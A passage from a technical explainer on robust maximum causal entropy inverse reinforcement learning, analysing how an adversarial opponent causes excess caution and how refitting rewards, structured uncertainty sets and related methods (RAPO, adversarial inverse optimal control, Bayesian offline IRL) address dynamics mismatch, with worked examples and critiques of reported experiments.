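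If the learner had the true reward, it would not need this caution, which comes from the game's penalty on risky states. The learner knows its own dynamics, T^L, so it could compute the best policy for them. The long route would be the right choice only if the learner's own moves failed on the ledge more than 5% of the time, and T^L would already include those failures. The algorithm includes the opponent to explain the expert's accidents, and the cautious planning is a side effect.

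The return lost through caution can't exceed the damage that the opponent would do to the ordinary policy, meaning the one that is best without an opponent. This is because the cautious policy, which is best against the opponent, earns at least as much without the opponent as with it, and against the opponent it earns at least as much as the ordinary policy does. In the example, the loss and the damage are both 0.81 at the switching point. Below a strength of 0.05, the opponent still does some damage, but caution doesn't reduce the return because the player keeps to the short route.

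### What the refit does to the caution

In robust MCE IRL the reward isn't given, and the refit ends only when the mixture's occupancy equals the expert's. Suppose only one policy in the learner's world produces that occupancy. The mixture must then be that policy, and the player follows from it:

π^player = ( π^mix − (1−α)π^opponent ) / α

This formula contains no reward, so θ has to change until the player's behavior matches the formula, however cautiously the player would plan with the true reward.

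For example, suppose the demonstrations show an expert who took the short route on 70% of trips and fell into the pit on a fifth of those. With so many falls the long route is better, so this expert isn't optimal. With α = 0.8 and the true reward, the player would always go the long way. But the mixture has to take the short route 70% of the time to match the demonstrations, so the refit raises the reward of the ledge until the player prefers the short route. The opponent then chooses the long route at the start, and the player must take the short one on 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% of trips.

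On the ledge, the opponent accounts for all the falls, so the player's own probability of falling tends to zero. In a world without slips, the player earns about 8.0 out of a possible 8.1, while standard MCE IRL, which copies the falls, earns about 5.6. Here the refit has removed the caution entirely, and the player uses the short route more often than the expert did.

The formula is exact only where the demonstrations determine the mixture, which they rarely do everywhere. Viano and colleagues call their linear system for a matching policy underdetermined. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves, for example, has 400 unknown action probabilities and at most 199 independent equations. Requiring nonnegative probabilities narrows the choice, but many mixtures may still reproduce the same occupancy. The algorithm can then match the expert while the player keeps some of its caution.

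### Deliberate choices that look like accidents

The same formula can remove behaviour that the expert intended. Suppose a guard goes to building A on four nights out of five and to building B on the fifth, and stays in the chosen building until morning. The guard's controls and the learner's always work, so the correct opponent strength is zero. This example is the three-state world M(0) with the two final states renamed, and γ is again 0.9.

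Standard MCE IRL reproduces the guard's behaviour exactly. In the robust version, the refit makes B slightly less valuable than A because the guard visited B less often. The opponent then always chooses B, and the algorithm counts some of the guard's visits to B as the opponent's interference and attributes only the rest to the player.

| Opponent strength | Player's visits to B | Inferred reward of A minus B |
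|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.154 |
| 0.05 | 15.8% | 0.196 |
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 0.257 |
| 0.15 | 5.9% | 0.362 |
| 0.2 | approaches 0 | grows without limit |

With an opponent strength of 0.2, the learner never checks the second building, even though the mixture still matches the demonstrations perfectly. At a fork with two branches, the player stops taking a branch if the expert deliberately took it on at most a fraction 1−α of visits.

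How much this matters depends on what the guard wanted. If the guard was optimal for a reward on states alone, they would use both buildings only if the two were equally good, so never going to B loses no return. If the split itself matters, as it does for a patrol, never going to B is a real loss. A sum of state rewards can't express that goal, but matching the occupancy can still achieve it by copying the split. If the guard is soft-optimal and A is worth only 0.154 more than B, always choosing A loses about 0.22 of the combined reward and entropy.

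The correction can also lower the true return when the expert's rare outcomes were lucky. Suppose A is worth 1 per step and B is worth 3. In the expert's world, the best action leads to A 80% of the time and B 20%, and no action reaches B more often. The learner can reach either building at will. The standard learner copies the 80/20 split and earns 12.6. With α = 0.8, the robust learner treats every visit to B as harmful interference, always goes to A and earns 9. The best policy earns 27. The robust learner does worse because the method assumes accidents are bad, though this example requires a large mismatch, since the learner must have a reliable way to B that the expert lacked.

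### When the refit can't remove the caution

So far, the mixture could match the expert, but an oversized opponent often makes that impossible. In the two-route example, suppose that nobody slips in either world and the expert always takes the short route. The two worlds are then identical, so any opponent is too strong.

The mixture can't match this expert, because the opponent pushes it into the pit with probability 1−α whenever it is on the ledge, and the expert never fell. The gradient steps therefore continue indefinitely, with conflicting effects on the player. They raise the reward of the ledge, which the mixture visits too rarely, and lower the rewards along the long route, which the expert never used. But they also keep lowering the reward of the pit, because the opponent keeps going there, and this makes the ledge look more dangerous.

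The rewards grow without limit, but the player's policy converges to one determined by their growth rates. The middle column of the table below gives the result for small gradient steps when each state has its own reward.

| Opponent strength | Short-route trips, one reward per state | Short-route trips, one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | approaches 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 86% | approaches 0 |
| 0.2 | 11% | approaches 0 |

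At a strength of 0.1, the refit undoes most of the caution. At 0.2, the falls into the pit have a larger effect than the refit, and the player goes the long way on 89% of trips. The player loses about 9% of its return even though there was no mismatch to protect against.

The last column shows what happens when the reward has few features. Suppose the only feature is a score of 1 at the goal, −1 at the pit and 0 everywhere else, and the algorithm has to find its weight. The true reward has this form. The mixture's total score is lower than the expert's, so the refit raises the weight, and it keeps raising it because the opponent never lets the score reach the expert's. But a larger weight scales the rewards at the goal and the pit equally, so it can't change which route is best against the opponent. The player ends up following the cautious plan from the first example.

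If each state had its own reward, the algorithm could reward the player for walking along the ledge. With only one feature, it can't do this without also rewarding the first state of the long route, which has the same score. In general, the more states share their features, the fewer ways the refit has to compensate for the opponent. A compact reward is usually attractive in inverse reinforcement learning because it needs less data and generalises to unvisited states, but in the robust version it also makes the size of the uncertainty set matter more.

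Viano and colleagues write that overestimating the opponent strength "would also slightly hinder the performance". Their four main grid worlds have a separate reward for each cell, so refitting the reward may have removed some of the caution. The small losses they saw with low-noise experts don't show how much the same opponent would hurt performance with a more restricted reward.

### Remedies from robust reinforcement learning

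Excess caution is an old problem in robust reinforcement learning, and recent papers offer several ways to reduce it. The three methods below were developed and tested for known rewards, so none of the experiments includes a refit.

**Growing the set during training.** Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small KL set and enlarge it as the agent learns. They decide how fast to do this from the variable λ in the formula for the worst case over a relative-entropy set with limit t. They show that the worst-case value changes with t at the rate

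−( γ/(1−γ) ) × average λ

where the average is over the states and actions that the policy meets under the worst-case dynamics. A large λ therefore means that a slightly larger set would cost the agent a lot. With t_max as the target size and c as a constant that sets the pace, each update is

t ← t − step × ( (γ/(1−γ)) × average λ + 2c(t − t_max) )

The last term pulls t towards the target, and the λ term holds it back while robustness is expensive for the agent.

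The two terms balance before t reaches its target, t_max. According to the paper's analysis, t settles below t_max by γ/(1−γ) times the average λ, divided by 2c. The agent may therefore finish with a smaller set than a fixed-size method uses, and some of the benefit may come from that smaller set rather than from growing the set gradually.

They tested the method on four simulated robots with three standard learning algorithms, using five training runs for each combination. One of the tests replaces the agent's action with a random one at a fixed probability, much like the opponent in robust MCE IRL, except that the opponent chooses harmful actions rather than random ones. The table gives average returns for the one-legged Hopper robot trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm.

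| Test condition | Ordinary PPO | Fixed large set | Growing set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of actions random | 789.5 | 352.8 | 962.5 |
| 50% of actions random | 248.3 | 64.5 | 291.5 |
| Physical parameters vary by up to 10% | 1082.6 | 528.6 | 1280.3 |

The fixed large set did worst in all three conditions, including the one with heavy interference, where a cautious agent should have an advantage. This suggests that the agent failed to learn, more than that it was too cautious. Satheesh and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the agent faced perturbations too early in training, before it could handle them. But the fixed set helped the Humanoid robot trained with another algorithm, DDPG, raising its return with 10% random actions from 929.2 to 1381.2.

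Satheesh and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.1% over the second-strongest method across all conditions. The advantage over ordinary training is less certain in some cases. For example, with half of Hopper's actions random, the 95% confidence intervals of ordinary PPO and the growing set overlap. The results tables have no column for an unperturbed robot, so they don't directly measure how much robustness reduces performance when nothing goes wrong.

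In a small world, easier training wouldn't help robust MCE IRL much, because value iteration solves the game exactly at any opponent strength. But gradually strengthening the opponent might help find the right reward. In the earlier example with the expert in M(0.4), gradient descent could reach a reversed reward if a tied opponent chose the wrong action first. Starting at α = 1 avoids the tie, because the standard method makes the good state worth 0.045 more than the bad one. An opponent introduced afterwards therefore chooses a2, and lowering α step by step to 0.6 leads to the correct solution.

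**Protecting performance under normal conditions.** Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train against difficult dynamics while trying to keep performance under familiar ones. Their method, RAPO, uses a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. It gives simulator k a weight proportional to

prior weight × exp(−βh_k)

where h_k is the value of the current policy in that simulator. Simulators in which the policy does badly therefore get more training time, but a limit on the KL divergence from the prior weights stops the worst one from taking over. A second network chooses how strongly to emphasise bad next states within another KL limit.

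One experiment compared RAPO with ordinary PPO on a simulated two-legged walker, varying mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal value. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO's returns stayed close to PPO's. Outside that range, RAPO's returns stayed high while PPO's collapsed.

A second task measures more clearly how much caution reduces performance. A quadrotor must move a load on a flexible cable along a set path. In the harder test, the load weighs 0.5 kg and the cable is 1 m long, both twice the largest training value, and the random forces are also twice as large. The table gives the tracking error in centimetres. PPO-DR trains on randomly varied simulators, EPOpt concentrates on the worst outcomes among them, and RARL trains against an adversary in a two-player game.

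| Method | Crashes, harder conditions | Error, harder conditions | Error, familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO-DR | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

Under familiar conditions, robustness raised the error by 21% for EPOpt, 12% for RARL and only about 1% for RAPO. The errors exclude flights that crashed, which probably flatters the methods that crashed most. The crash rates are less precise than they look. Kim and Sreenath say they are based on 20 episodes, and with so few, a method that never crashed could still have a true crash rate of up to about 14%. (Rates of 12% and 16% aren't possible with exactly 20 episodes, so there may have been 20 per training run.)

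They also show that the difference between a policy's ordinary and worst-case values grows at most in proportion to the square root of the KL limit. By the ceiling argument above, the same bound applies to the return lost through caution. Halving this bound requires a KL limit a quarter as large.

In robust MCE IRL, normal conditions are those of the learner's own world, and protecting performance there would directly counter the cautious planning. But the algorithm could only protect performance under θ. If the refit has classed the guard's visits to building B as accidents, a policy that does well under θ will still skip those visits.

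Adding structure to the set can shrink it to only plausible dynamics, so the learner has fewer dangers to plan for and attributes fewer choices to the adversary. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume that every transition distribution is a weighted average of a few known ones, which they call basis modes. The adversary can change the weights within a limit but can't add new modes.

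One illustration in the paper has three possible next states and two modes with equal weights. If the adversary can shift up to 1/8 of the weight from one mode to the other, the possible distributions form a short line segment. The smallest ordinary total-variation ball that covers this segment has a radius of 0.1 and also contains many distributions that are not on the segment.

Suppose the three next states are worth 10, 8 and −10, and the modes give them probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0). With equal weights on the modes, the expected value is 9. The mixture adversary can lower it only to 8.8, because neither mode leads to the third state. The ball's adversary can move 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value to 7. This reduction is ten times as large, even though the ball is only just large enough to contain the mixture set.

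Liu and Xu prove that the ordinary set can be strictly more conservative in this way. They also prove that, for sets based on total variation, the loss from learning with limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded trajectories. They report that their algorithms learn policies that are more robust to changes in the environment than those of non-robust algorithms. The claim that their method is less conservative rests on the comparison of the sets, not on this result.

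For the two cars, the modes could be the dynamics with the weakest and the strongest plausible brakes. The adversary could then no longer cause a crash on an empty road. However, the set is still rectangular, so the adversary could use different brakes in each situation.

Structure would also help in the guard example. If neither mode allows the controls to fail at the fork, the opponent can't have caused any visits to building B, and the refit must attribute them to the guard's own choice. But this requires knowing in advance where the expert's controls could have failed. If the modes leave out a failure that did happen, the learner will again copy the accident as if the expert had wanted it.

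## Other ways to combine reward learning with uncertain dynamics

Robust MCE IRL assumes a small environment, a learner that knows its own dynamics, and a policy that will act in that same environment. Related methods drop one or more of these assumptions. They also differ in what the adversary controls, and some have no explicit adversary.

| Method | Who chooses the dynamics | Allowed dynamics | What the learner needs | Where the policy acts |
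|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust relative entropy IRL | an opponent | the learner's own, with some actions replaced | expert's average features, simulator of the learner's world | learner's world |
| Robust adversarial imitation | an opponent | the simulator's, with some actions replaced | state-only demonstrations, imperfect simulator | expert's world |
| Adversarial inverse optimal control | nobody (the adversary chooses the expert's policy) | both worlds are known | demonstrations, both sets of dynamics | learner's world |
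| Offline IRL with penalties | nobody | one model estimated from data | recorded states and actions | expert's world |
| Bayesian IRL | the fitting procedure | any model, scored by its fit to the data | recorded states and actions | expert's world |

### Continuous states and actions

The robust relative entropy IRL that Viano and colleagues used for GaussianGrid replaces value iteration with sampling. Each round begins by running the mixture policy in the learner's world and recording trajectories. For a trajectory τ, the algorithm averages the features of the states visited and calls the result f(τ). It then weights the trajectories by

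P(τ|θ) ∝ exp( θ·f(τ) )

and updates the reward weights θ with the gradient

f_E − Σ_τ P(τ|θ) f(τ)

where f_E is the expert's average. After several such steps, it plays the game repeatedly and improves both policies by policy gradient. It makes the player's actions more likely if high returns followed them, and does the opposite for the opponent.

The proof that the inner loop converges doesn't carry over, because it relied on exact sweeps over all states. The pseudocode also departs from the game it is meant to solve, because its returns contain only rewards and not the player's entropy bonus.

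The weights also do not account for how the trajectories were sampled. Suppose every trajectory either succeeds, with a feature of 1, or fails, with a feature of 0, and the expert succeeds 80% of the time. If the sampling policy succeeds half the time, θ must rise to log 4, about 1.39, for the weighted share of successes to reach 80%. If the improved mixture policy then succeeds 80% of the time, the same θ gives a weighted share of 94%, so the gradient lowers θ, and with enough steps θ falls to zero.

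This may not harm the policies, since a reward of zero does not favor any change to them. But the final θ then gives no information about what the expert wanted. Dividing each weight by the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the sampling policy to its probability under some fixed policy would remove the problem. The unknown transition probabilities cancel out of that ratio.

The opponent also cannot fully reproduce the noise in GaussianGrid, where this algorithm beat its standard version. The noise moves the agent 0.1 towards the origin. The opponent can push the agent in that direction, but an action within the stated limits moves it at most about 0.07.

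### Training in a simulator for use in the expert's world

Sometimes the policy has to work in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, but is trained in an inaccurate simulator. For example, an engineer might record a robot in a warehouse, train an imitator in a simulator that uses the wrong weight for the robot, and then run the imitator in the warehouse. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, a follow-up paper by Viano and colleagues, addresses this case.

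The three-state world shows why an opponent might help even more here. Suppose a1 never fails in the simulator, M(0), but fails 20% of the time in the real world, M(0.2). Standard matching in the simulator produces a policy that takes a1 only 80% of the time, because it reproduces the expert's accidental failures. In the real world a fifth of those attempts also fail, so the policy reaches the good state only 64% of the time and earns about 2.5, compared with the expert's 5.4. With an opponent of strength 0.2, the player learns to take a1 almost every time and earns close to 5.4.

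The follow-up builds on generative adversarial imitation learning from observation (GAILfO). A neural network called the discriminator, D(s,s′), estimates the probability that a move from s to s′ came from the learner instead of the expert. The learner's reward for the move is −log D(s,s′), which is high when the move looks like the expert's. The discriminator and the policy improve together during training.

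Robust GAILfO adds the opponent from the original method. The discriminator learns from the trajectories of the mixture policy, and a policy gradient method updates both players. This time the returns include the player's entropy. Any robust planner could replace the policy gradient method. Viano and colleagues prefer using an opponent to training on many randomised simulators because it needs only one simulator.

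The follow-up defines the uncertainty set as the dynamics that some opponent policy can produce, so the game's value equals the robust value, whereas in the original paper it is only an upper bound.

But a smaller set is less likely to contain the expert's transition dynamics. Viano and colleagues write that α must be chosen so that the set contains them, and I can find no way to do this for their simulated robots.

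The robots respond deterministically to their controls, so the same action in the same state leads to one next state in the simulator and a different one for a heavier robot. Every member of the set gives the simulator's next state a probability of at least α. The heavier robot has zero probability of reaching it from there, so it is outside the set for any positive α. Any protection against a wrong mass or friction is therefore an experimental finding and doesn't follow from the worst-case argument.

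The experiments use up to five standard robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The learner gets ten state-only demonstrations and trains for about 3 million steps in a simulator where the robot's mass or joint friction is between half and twice the real value. Viano and colleagues test seven opponent strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with three training runs each. They report that the robust version clearly outperforms the standard one in the real environment.

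Their appendix lists the best α below 1 for every combination of robot and mismatch. The standard method did better in four of the 40 cases, which the appendix marks: Hopper with half or three quarters of the real friction, and Swimmer with half or three quarters of the real mass. However, the robust method had seven attempts at each case and the standard method had one. If the opponent made no difference, the best of seven attempts would win about 35 of the 40 comparisons by luck. The evidence therefore has to come from the size of the improvements, which the paper gives only as curves.

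Two details in the same lists also suggest that the results are quite noisy. The robust version does better in every case with no mismatch, where there is nothing to protect against (though training with an opponent might help in other ways). The best α for the unmodified HalfCheetah robot is 0.999 in one list and 0.98 in the other, although the environment is the same.

Viano and colleagues checked for this kind of selection effect on the GaussianGrid task by retraining with new random seeds at the chosen values of α, and found no sign of it. They don't report the same check for the robots.

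Choosing α this way also requires trials in the real environment. If each of the 24 policies for one mismatch (eight values of α, including 1, with three seeds each) ran for the stated 100,000 steps, they would take 2.4 million steps in total, nearly as many as it took to train one policy, though a practical user could run fewer. Viano and colleagues also suggest running a safe policy in both the simulator and the real environment and using the difference between its returns as a lower bound on the mismatch. They warn that the best α also depends on details of the algorithm, such as how often it updates each player.

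### An adversary that chooses the expert's policy

Chen, Monfort and colleagues use the adversary differently in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (2016). (Inverse optimal control is another name for inverse reinforcement learning.) Their method is for a learner whose body differs from the demonstrator's, such as a robot that has to walk around barriers the demonstrator could step over. The learner knows both sets of dynamics but not how the demonstrator would behave in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

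The adversary therefore picks a policy for the demonstrator. It may pick any policy that has the same average features as the demonstrations, and it picks the one that makes the learner's imitation look worst:

min over π^learner, max over π^expert: E[ Σ_t loss(s_t^learner, s_t^expert) ]

The learner moves under T^L and the imagined expert under T^E. The loss measures how far apart they are at each time, for example by the distance between their positions.

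To solve this, the algorithm assigns a weight to each feature, as in standard MCE IRL, which leaves a zero-sum game between two policies. A full table of the game, with a row for each deterministic learner policy and a column for each deterministic expert policy, would be far too large, so the algorithm starts with a few rows and columns. It finds the equilibrium of this small game, computes each side's best response by value iteration, adds these responses to the small table, and repeats until neither side can improve. An outer loop adjusts the weights until the imagined expert's features match the demonstrations.

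Unlike robust MCE IRL, this approach guarantees that the learner's expected imitation loss can't exceed the value of the game if the true expert policy is among those the adversary may choose. The guarantee doesn't cover the true return.

How much that matters depends on the loss. Suppose the learner is again in M(0) and the expert in M(0.2), and the loss is 1 whenever they are in different states. The expert was in the good state on 80% of trips. A learner that copies this share is in a different state from the expert 32% of the time, while one that always goes to the good state differs only 20% of the time. The learner therefore always takes a1 and earns the full 9, without an opponent or an α to choose.

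It does so because the expert was usually in the good state. The method does not infer that the visits to the bad state were accidents. If a1 failed 51% of the time for the expert, the same learner would always go to the bad state and earn −9. In the previous section's example, it would also omit the guard's deliberate visits to building B.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation in a 9 × 9 grid, with 100 trajectories for training and 100 for testing. In one test, the expert's moves always worked, while the learner's worked with a probability between 0.9 and 0.5. In another, between 20 and 60 obstacles blocked the learner but not the expert. The adversarial method had a lower loss than maximum margin planning in both tests. The expert was more capable than the learner in these tests, so they complement the robust MCE IRL experiments, where the opponent helped mainly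 with less reliable experts.

They also trained the method on 23 recordings of a human operator panning a camera at high-school basketball games and tested it on another 23. Its error was lower than that of several regression methods, but this task involves no difference in dynamics. Neither experiment includes maximum causal entropy as a baseline, so we can't tell how that method would have performed under the same mismatch.

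The paper criticises maximum entropy methods on theoretical grounds. Without discounting, an agent may be able to go round a loop any number of times before it finishes. If each round offers two routes with the same cost C, the number of possible paths doubles every time, and their total weight is finite only if C is greater than log 2. An irrelevant loop can therefore constrain the inferred costs. The discounted version used in robust MCE IRL avoids infinite totals because its soft Bellman equations have a solution for every reward.

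Viano and colleagues leave this method out of their comparison because it needs continued access to the expert's environment. A learner with only a batch of demonstrations can't compute the imagined expert's features or best replies.

### Learning the dynamics from the demonstrations

Offline methods learn from recorded states and actions, without a simulator. They usually estimate a model of the dynamics from this data first, then run inverse reinforcement learning inside the model. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy trained this way can exploit errors in the model, because training steers it toward regions where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

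Many recent methods deal with this by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. Such a penalty is closely related to the contamination set. Suppose an adversary may redirect a share δ(s,a) of the probability to the worst state, whose value is m. The discounted next value of action a is then

γ(1−δ)E_a[V] + γδm = γE_a[V] − γδ( E_a[V] − m )

The last term is a penalty that grows with δ. Unlike the opponent strength in robust MCE IRL, δ can differ between actions. It can be close to zero for an action with thousands of recorded examples and close to one for an action nobody tried. This would avoid some of the caution caused by using one opponent strength everywhere. But designing an uncertainty measure that gives sensible values of δ is difficult in practice, and state-only demonstrations don't provide the necessary data.

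### Inferring what the expert believed

An expert's choices depend on what the expert thinks will happen, which may differ from what does happen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) therefore treats the expert's reward, the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics as unknown. It estimates all three together on the grounds that a wrong transition model can distort the inferred reward.

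The Bayesian method extends this idea to larger problems. It models the expert as soft-optimal for a reward R and believed dynamics T̂, and looks for the pair that maximises the average over the data of

log π(a|s) + λ log T̂(s′|s,a)

The first term measures how well the pair explains the expert's actions, and the second measures how well the believed dynamics predict the recorded transitions. The number λ reflects the assumed accuracy of the expert's beliefs.

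With a large λ, the fitting procedure chooses pessimistic dynamics wherever there are no data, even though the method has no explicit adversary. When the log-probabilities of the expert's actions are summed along a trajectory, the values of successive states cancel, as in standard MCE IRL, and they cancel nearly exactly if T̂ predicts the recorded transitions well. This leaves the expert's total reward minus the value of the starting state in the model. Maximising this difference over T̂ makes the starting state's value as low as possible, while λ stops T̂ from contradicting the data.

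The same reasoning applies to a single choice. If the expert never took an action, assuming that the action leads somewhere bad makes the expert's behaviour look most reasonable. The learner then has no reason to try it.

Different combinations of reward and belief can explain the same actions. Suppose an expert in M(0) takes a1 on 80% of trips. If the expert knows that a2 always leads to the bad state, the good state must be worth about 0.154 more per step than the bad one. If the expert wrongly believes that a2 leads to the good state half the time, the difference must be about 0.308, and if the expert believes it does so 90% of the time, the difference must be 1.54. All three explanations fit the actions equally well. In the recorded transitions a2 always leads to the bad state, so with any positive λ the method selects the first explanation, even if the expert held one of the false beliefs.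 Observing choices in more states could help to separate beliefs from rewards. The paper says only that its prior alleviates the ambiguity to some extent.

The paper proposes two algorithms that train a soft-optimal policy inside an ensemble of learned models and update the reward and dynamics more slowly. The version for large λ raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the learner's simulated ones. It then adjusts the dynamics so that they make the learner's simulated actions less valuable but still predict the data. According to the paper, the algorithms outperform the leading offline methods on MuJoCo tasks without using a hand-designed penalty.

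A theorem limits the difference between the expert's and the learner's returns, both measured in the real environment:

difference ≤ ε_π/(1−γ) + γ(C+1)R_max √(2ε_T) / (1−γ)²

Here ε_T is the KL divergence between the real and the estimated dynamics, averaged over the states and actions the expert visits, and C limits how much the learner's visits can differ from the expert's. R_max is the largest absolute reward plus log|A|. The averaging is an advantage over Theorem 1 of Viano and colleagues, which uses the largest error over all state-action pairs, but the estimated dynamics must still be very accurate for the bound to be small. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and C = 1, ε_T must be below about 0.000005 to keep the last term below 1.

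The other term isn't zero even if the learner recovers everything perfectly. The policy error ε_π is the average of −log π over the expert's actions, and for a perfect copy it equals the expert's entropy. If the expert chooses evenly between two actions, this term is 6.9 even though the true difference is zero.

Unlike robust MCE IRL, the Bayesian method returns to the expert's world, so it doesn't solve the problem of the two cars.

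### How much the entropy bonus already protects against

One objection to adding an adversary is that a soft-optimal policy is already robust, because its entropy bonus stops it from relying on a single action. For disturbances of the reward, this can be made exact. For any policy π and any distribution q over the actions in a state,

−Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) ≤ −Σ_a π(a|s) log q(a|s)

with equality when q = π. The left side is the entropy, so reward plus entropy equals the policy's lowest return against an adversary who may add −log q(a|s) to the reward for any q. The soft-optimal policy is the best reply to this adversary.

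The adversary's options are limited, though. With two actions and a uniform q, it adds 0.69 to both, and it can lower the amount for one only by raising it for the other. The entropy bonus therefore protects against being wrong about which action is better, but not against both being worse than expected.

One can treat a change in the dynamics the same way, by adding its effect on each action's discounted future value to that action's reward. The bonus then protects against some changes that harm one action and help another. It protects against a change that harms every action, such as brakes that fail whatever the driver does, only if one accepts a lower guaranteed return.

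In the two-route example from the previous section, a soft-optimal agent that has no opponent and expects no slips takes the short route along the ledge on about 69% of trips. If a fifth of its attempts on the ledge then end in the pit, its return is about 5.6. Always taking the short route would give a return of 4.9, and always taking the long route 7.3. Randomising therefore helps, but only as a hedge, because the agent would take the long route just as often if that were the dangerous one.

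The entropy bonus has a more basic limit in inverse reinforcement learning. It may protect a policy against some errors in a given reward, but the standard method already includes it and still loses 3.6 in the three-state world. The method matches accidents that its own dynamics can't explain, which distorts the reward that the policy is trained on.
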